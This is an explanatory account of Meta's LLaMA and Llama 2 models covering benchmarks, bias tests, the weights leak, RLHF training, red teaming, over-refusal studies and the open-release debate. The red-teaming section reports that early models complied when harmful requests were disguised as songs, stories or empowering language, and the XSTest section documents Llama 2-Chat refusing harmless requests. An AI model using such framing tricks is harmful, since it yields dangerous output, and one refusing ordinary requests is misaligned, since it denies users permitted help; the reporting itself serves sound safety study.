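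On MMLU, LLaMA-65B trailed Chinchilla by four points and PaLM by six. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the cause was a shortage of books and academic papers in the training data. They used 177 gigabytes of these, while the other two models were trained on up to two terabytes of books. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Brief fine-tuning on instructions raised the score to 68.9%, still well below the 77.4% of the best OpenAI model they cite.

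With one answer per problem, LLaMA-65B scored 50.9% on GSM8k, a set of school-level math problems, just behind the 52.4% of Minerva-62B, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics. When each model answered every problem many times and its most common answer was scored, LLaMA led by 69.7% to 68.5%. On the harder MATH collection, Minerva led by 27.6% to 10.6% on single answers.

Small gaps in any of these tables deserve little weight. The team trained each size only once, so it is unknown how much the scores would change with another random seed. It also took many of the rivals' scores from their own papers, where the researchers may have phrased the questions differently, which can affect scores a great deal. On one reading test, Chinchilla scored 86.8% and GPT-3 58.1%, but Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the two figures are not comparable because the prompts had different formats.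 LLaMA-13B's 0.3-point lead over GPT-3 on HellaSwag could easily be noise, though noise is a less likely explanation for its lead across most of the tests.

### Toxicity, bias and truthfulness

For toxicity, the team gave each model about 100,000 prompts to complete and had an outside program, Perspective API, score the results from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The average was 0.106 for the 7B model and 0.128 for the 65B model. Asking for a polite and respectful completion lowered the 7B model's score to 0.081 but raised the 65B model's to 0.141. The paper quotes 0.087 for Chinchilla and warns that the methods differ. The difference is large because Hoffmann and colleagues got that figure from text Chinchilla produced without a prompt.

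CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one that reverses the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50%. LLaMA-65B averaged 66.6%, slightly better than GPT-3 (67.2%) and OPT, Meta's earlier open model (69.5%). It was less biased than both on race, at 57.0%, but more biased on religion, at 79.0%.

Another test, WinoGender, checks whether a model uses stereotypes about jobs to work out whom a pronoun refers to. If a nurse tells a patient that "his" shift is about to end, the shift is the nurse's, but a model that associates nurses with women may choose the patient. LLaMA-65B was right on 72.1% of all sentences with male pronouns, but on only 63.3% of those where the right answer went against the stereotype. Accuracy fell less with female pronouns, from 78.8% to 75.0%.

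TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. LLaMA-65B answered truthfully 57% of the time, about twice GPT-3's 28%. Touvron and colleagues say that these tests are not enough to understand the model's risks. All four measure the model's default output and do not examine deliberate misuse, which became the main worry after the model leaked.

### Credit among the 14 authors

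The LLaMA paper's title page lists its five contact authors, Touvron, Lavril, Izacard, Grave and Lample, as equal contributors. It therefore only weakly supports the common description of Touvron as LLaMA's leader.

Grave and Lample are listed last among the 14 authors. Machine learning papers often put the senior people who guided a project last, so Touvron, Lavril and Izacard may have done more of the daily work while Grave and Lample directed it. This is only an inference from the convention, since the paper doesn't list who did what.

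Business Insider calls Lample and Timothée Lacroix "two of Llama's key architects", although Lacroix is not among the five with the mark. Izacard and Grave already had a strong record in language work. Hoffmann and colleagues used one of their systems as the best published result for answering questions with the help of documents. Touvron's background was in images. The acknowledgements also list other Meta staff who helped with data collection, duplicate removal, evaluation and training stability.

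The Llama 2 paper does list roles, and it puts Touvron among seven people under "Science and Engineering Leadership". For the first LLaMA, he is most safely described as one of five main contributors and the first-named author. He may have led that project, but its paper does not establish this.

### A restricted release and a leak

Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. Academics, government bodies, civil-society organisations and industrial laboratories could apply for the parameters, and Meta would decide case by case. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said these limits were meant to maintain integrity and prevent misuse. It also argued that researchers without large computers needed access to such models to study problems like bias and false answers.

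Another, more recent reason for caution was the failure of Galactica, a model for scientific text that FAIR had opened to everyone in November 2022. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, reports that it invented references and wrote confidently about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and that Meta's researchers shut down the demonstration after three days. Asked why LLaMA was not fully open, Yann LeCun replied that the last time, "people threw vitriol at our face".

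The restriction lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a file-sharing link to the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the copies kept spreading. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the effort had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

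In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses. Their main complaint was that Meta should have foreseen the leak and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They argued that a company can correct a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but cannot recall one that anyone can download. As an example, they wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son to ask for money, while LLaMA complied.

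They asked nine questions, with answers due by 15 June. The questions included how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had put in place, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach".

The leak also revealed how many people wanted the model. LeCun told Goldman that developers and researchers wrote to him, to Zuckerberg and to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging Meta to release it openly. The company's leaders began holding weekly calls about what to do with the next model.

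## Llama 2: human feedback, safety tests and open release

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, and this time anyone who accepted the licence could use it, including businesses. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of model in *Llama 2*. The pretrained models continue a text, as LLaMA did. The others, named Llama 2-Chat, answer questions and follow instructions, as ChatGPT does, and most of the paper is about how the team produced and tested them.

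Pretraining changed less. The team used 2 trillion tokens of public text and doubled the amount of text the model could process at once, to 4,096 tokens. The 70B model scored 68.9% on MMLU, up from 63.4% for LLaMA-65B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The team also ran a few controlled tests of its design changes, which the LLaMA paper had not done. In one, it trained 30B models on 150 billion tokens each and found that those with grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model is running, scored about as well as those with standard attention.

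### Written answers and ranked pairs

A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, because that is a plausible way for the text to continue. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Public collections contained millions of such pairs, but Touvron and colleagues found that many lacked variety or quality. The model improved when they instead used a much smaller set written by paid annotators, and they stopped after collecting 27,540 pairs.

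The team checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It therefore shifted more of the annotators' effort from writing answers to judging them. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose the better one, rating it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so the quality of the model's answers was no longer limited by how well the annotators could write.

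Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356. Two public collections of the same kind from Anthropic together had about 166,000. The team kept using answers from its newest models, because a system trained to score an old model's answers soon becomes unreliable on a new one's.

### Two reward models

Annotators can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so the team trained reward models to predict which answers annotators would prefer. A reward model starts as a copy of the chat model, but its last layer gives a single score for an answer instead of predicting the next token.

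The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict. A clear explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness but 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help a car dealer sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

Both models learned from pairs of answers, using this loss or a variant of it:

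$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the answer the annotator chose, and y_r is the rejected one. The reward model's score for an answer is r, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The margin, m, is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference, so the gap between the scores must be wider to keep the loss small.

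Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, so the gap is 1.5 in every row below. These scores are invented, but the margins are the smaller of two sets that the team tried.

| Annotator's rating | Margin | Gap minus margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1.17 | 0.27 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

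Training pushes the two responses' scores further apart when annotators clearly preferred one than when the choice was close.

The margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% overall and from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs. Margins up to three times as large helped slightly more on clear pairs but did worse on near-ties.

The final helpfulness model agreed with the annotators on only 63.2% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. Agreement ranged from 80.7% on pairs where one answer was significantly better to 54.7% where the annotator barely had a preference. Annotators also agree with each other less on close pairs, so the low figure is less worrying than it looks.

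### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Training a model against such scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The team produced five successive versions this way. The early versions used only rejection sampling, in which the 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the 70B model on the best one. The team also trained the smaller models on the 70B model's best answers, a form of distillation, which Touvron had used in DeiT.

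The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhymes. The team had trained it only on answers from the second version, and it had apparently lost some abilities gained in earlier training. The team then added the best answers from all previous versions to the training data, and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

For the last stage the team added proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The model writes one answer to a prompt, receives a score, and has its parameters adjusted before it writes the next batch. The training maximises this reward:

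$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

In this formula, g is the answer, p is the prompt, and R̃_c is a rescaled score from the reward models. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model being trained, π_θ, moves away from the starting model, π_0. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, a model can produce answers that score highly by exploiting flaws in the reward model, even though people dislike them.

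The reward score came from the safety model if the team had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model. In a test, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the rule could miss many unsafe answers to untagged prompts.

Three raters compared answers from Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT on each of about 4,000 prompts. The raters preferred Llama's answers on 36% of prompts and ChatGPT's on 32.5%, with ties on the other 31.5%. This is decent evidence that the two were close in ordinary conversation, but the raters often disagreed, and the prompts included no programming, where the pretrained Llama 2 was well behind GPT-3.5.

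The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before the conversation. The team had used the same system prompt to instruct both ChatGPT and Llama to give safe and respectful answers. When the team removed ChatGPT's system prompt, Llama's win rate rose to 44%.

### Red teaming and safety ratings

Before the release, more than 350 people tried to make the models produce harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. They included Meta employees, contract workers and outside vendors, with experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They found that early models often complied when the harmful request came as a song or story, or in positive and empowering language.

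The team used these conversations for further training and then repeated the exercise. On the 7B model, the number of successful attacks fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. A new model typically resisted about 90% of the attacks that had worked on the one before. Both figures are encouraging, but the second is partly a result of the team fixing weaknesses it already knew about. The testers also checked whether the models would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues say only that those findings were "marginal" and mitigated, which is too little detail for an outsider to assess. They delayed the release of the 34B model because they had not had enough time to red-team it.

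The main safety comparison used 1,974 prompts written to provoke bad answers, 623 of them conversations with several turns. Three raters scored each answer from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and of three open models, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. It did worst on unqualified advice, such as medical or financial advice without a disclaimer.

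The raters agreed closely on Llama's answers, but Touvron and colleagues warn that the prompt set was limited, that the guidelines and ratings were subjective, and that the content standards were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat. The bias is the most serious problem, because the model had been trained to follow Meta's own idea of a safe answer, while rivals had trained theirs to other standards. The test is therefore better evidence that the training worked as intended than that Llama was safer than ChatGPT.

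A model can also avoid violations by giving unhelpful answers. Falcon's violation rate was close to that of the 34B Llama model, but its answers were often too short to help, so its average rating was only 3.88, compared with 4.45 for the Llama model.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Soon after the release, users complained that Llama 2-Chat refused innocent requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this with 250 questions that sound unsafe but aren't, such as how to kill weeds or where to buy a can of coke. They classified every answer by hand.

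| Model | Refused fully | Refused partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A partial refusal might include a warning that killing time at an airport is unsafe, followed by suggestions for doing it. With its original system prompt, Llama fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues think the model reacted too strongly to particular words. Mistral also complied with extremely unsafe requests, so its low score isn't a clear success.

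Touvron and colleagues had tested for this problem themselves by training versions of the model with different amounts of safety data and using a classifier to detect false refusals. The false refusal rate was between 0.006% and 0.05% on ordinary prompts, or one to eight refusals in roughly 16,000 prompts. It was between 15% and 27% on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. On both sets, the rate rose with the amount of safety data. One model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it mistook it for a drug.

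The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The 38% and the 27% both come from prompts designed to cause refusals, so neither estimates what a typical user would experience. The 0.05% is closer, but it probably understates the rate in real use, because the annotators' prompts may have contained fewer alarming words than real users' questions, and a classifier can miss partial refusals that a human reader would notice.

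The average helpfulness score stayed level as the team added safety data, but an average reveals little about rare failures. In one example, a user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The model trained on all the safety data declined, saying that such opinions were inappropriate in a professional setting. After an early version of the XSTest results and other criticism, the Llama 2 team stopped using the system prompt by default.

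### Credit for Llama 2 and later models

The Llama 2 title page marks Touvron and Thomas Scialom as equal contributors and corresponding authors. It lists Touvron first and Scialom last, and labels Louis Martin and Kevin Stone each "second author". The appendix names seven science and engineering leaders in alphabetical order: Guillem Cucurull, Naman Goyal, Martin, Scialom, Ruan Silva, Stone and Touvron. Together, the two lists are good evidence that Touvron was one of the project's leaders.

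The Llama 2 paper doesn't specify how Touvron and Scialom divided the work. Scialom probably had a large part in the RLHF. The team cites research he led in 2020 for the method of fine-tuning a model on its own best-scoring answers. He and seven others on the Llama 2 paper had also worked on Galactica, Meta's short-lived science model. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks four of the original LLaMA researchers, Joulin, Grave, Lample and Lacroix, for helping to start the work.

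Touvron appears to have had a smaller role in Code Llama. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) lists five core contributors, and neither Touvron nor Scialom is among them. But the team started from Llama 2's pretrained models, trained most sizes on another 500 billion tokens, mainly code, and reused data from the fifth round of Llama 2's RLHF to teach the models to follow instructions. That data contained little programming, so the team generated about 14,000 more examples and ran each program against tests. The tests replaced human judgement at lower cost, but most conversation can't be checked this way.

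Touvron was more closely involved in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists him as a core contributor, meaning someone who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration. The paper lists more than 200 core contributors alphabetically by first name, so the list doesn't show whether he led any part of the work. His core status does show that he was still working mainly on language models after Llama 2, which is unclear from his list of papers in DBLP.

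Scialom discussed Llama 2 publicly, for example on the Super Data Science Podcast (*SDS 713*). Touvron does not appear to have set out his views on safety, risk or openness in a talk or interview, or by signing a statement. The arguments in the joint papers are not evidence of what he personally thinks.

### The argument over open release

The Llama 2 paper makes several arguments for releasing the models. Outside researchers can find faults the developer missed. Small companies can build products without paying for pretraining, which took 3.3 million GPU-hours. More people learn how the technology works, so expertise is not confined to a few large firms. Touvron and colleagues conclude that open release, "when done safely", will be a net benefit to society.

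XSTest gives the first argument some support, because outsiders found a fault and Meta responded within months. But Röttger and colleagues found GPT-4's faults through OpenAI's paid interface, so this kind of testing does not always need open weights.

The strongest objection is that Meta's safety work protects only the chat model as Meta shipped it. Anyone with the files can change the system prompt, fine-tune the model on harmful material, or start from the pretrained version, which has had no safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, the pretrained 70B model gave toxic answers 24.6% of the time and the chat model 0.01%. The team had deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly so that the model could learn to detect hate speech. It told developers to add their own safety training, but a malicious user has no reason to. As the senators had pointed out after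 the LLaMA leak, Meta can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Mark Zuckerberg had defended openness partly by arguing that existing systems were still limited, and said Meta would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence, according to The Decoder. That was a reasonable defence of Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4, but it weakens as models improve. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought the danger was already close enough to act on. He called OpenAI's earlier openness "wrong" and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that releasing AI openly was unwise, according to Fortune (2023).

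The licence requires users to follow a policy that forbids illegal uses. This gives Meta grounds to object to misuse but no way to stop someone who is running the model privately. Because of the licence's restrictions, many people don't accept the term "open source" for Llama. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a review from the week of the release, praised the paper's technical detail but said the model was not truly open source.

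Later licences kept strict conditions. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that a company with more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta to use it. Anyone who uses the model to build and distribute another must begin the new model's name with "Llama". People and companies based in the European Union get no rights to the Llama 4 models themselves, although they may use products that contain them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, argues that Meta's licences don't meet it.

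Grattafiori and colleagues argued for openness again in 2024 and hoped that Llama 3 would encourage the rest of the industry to follow. Meta has since released at least one proprietary model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.
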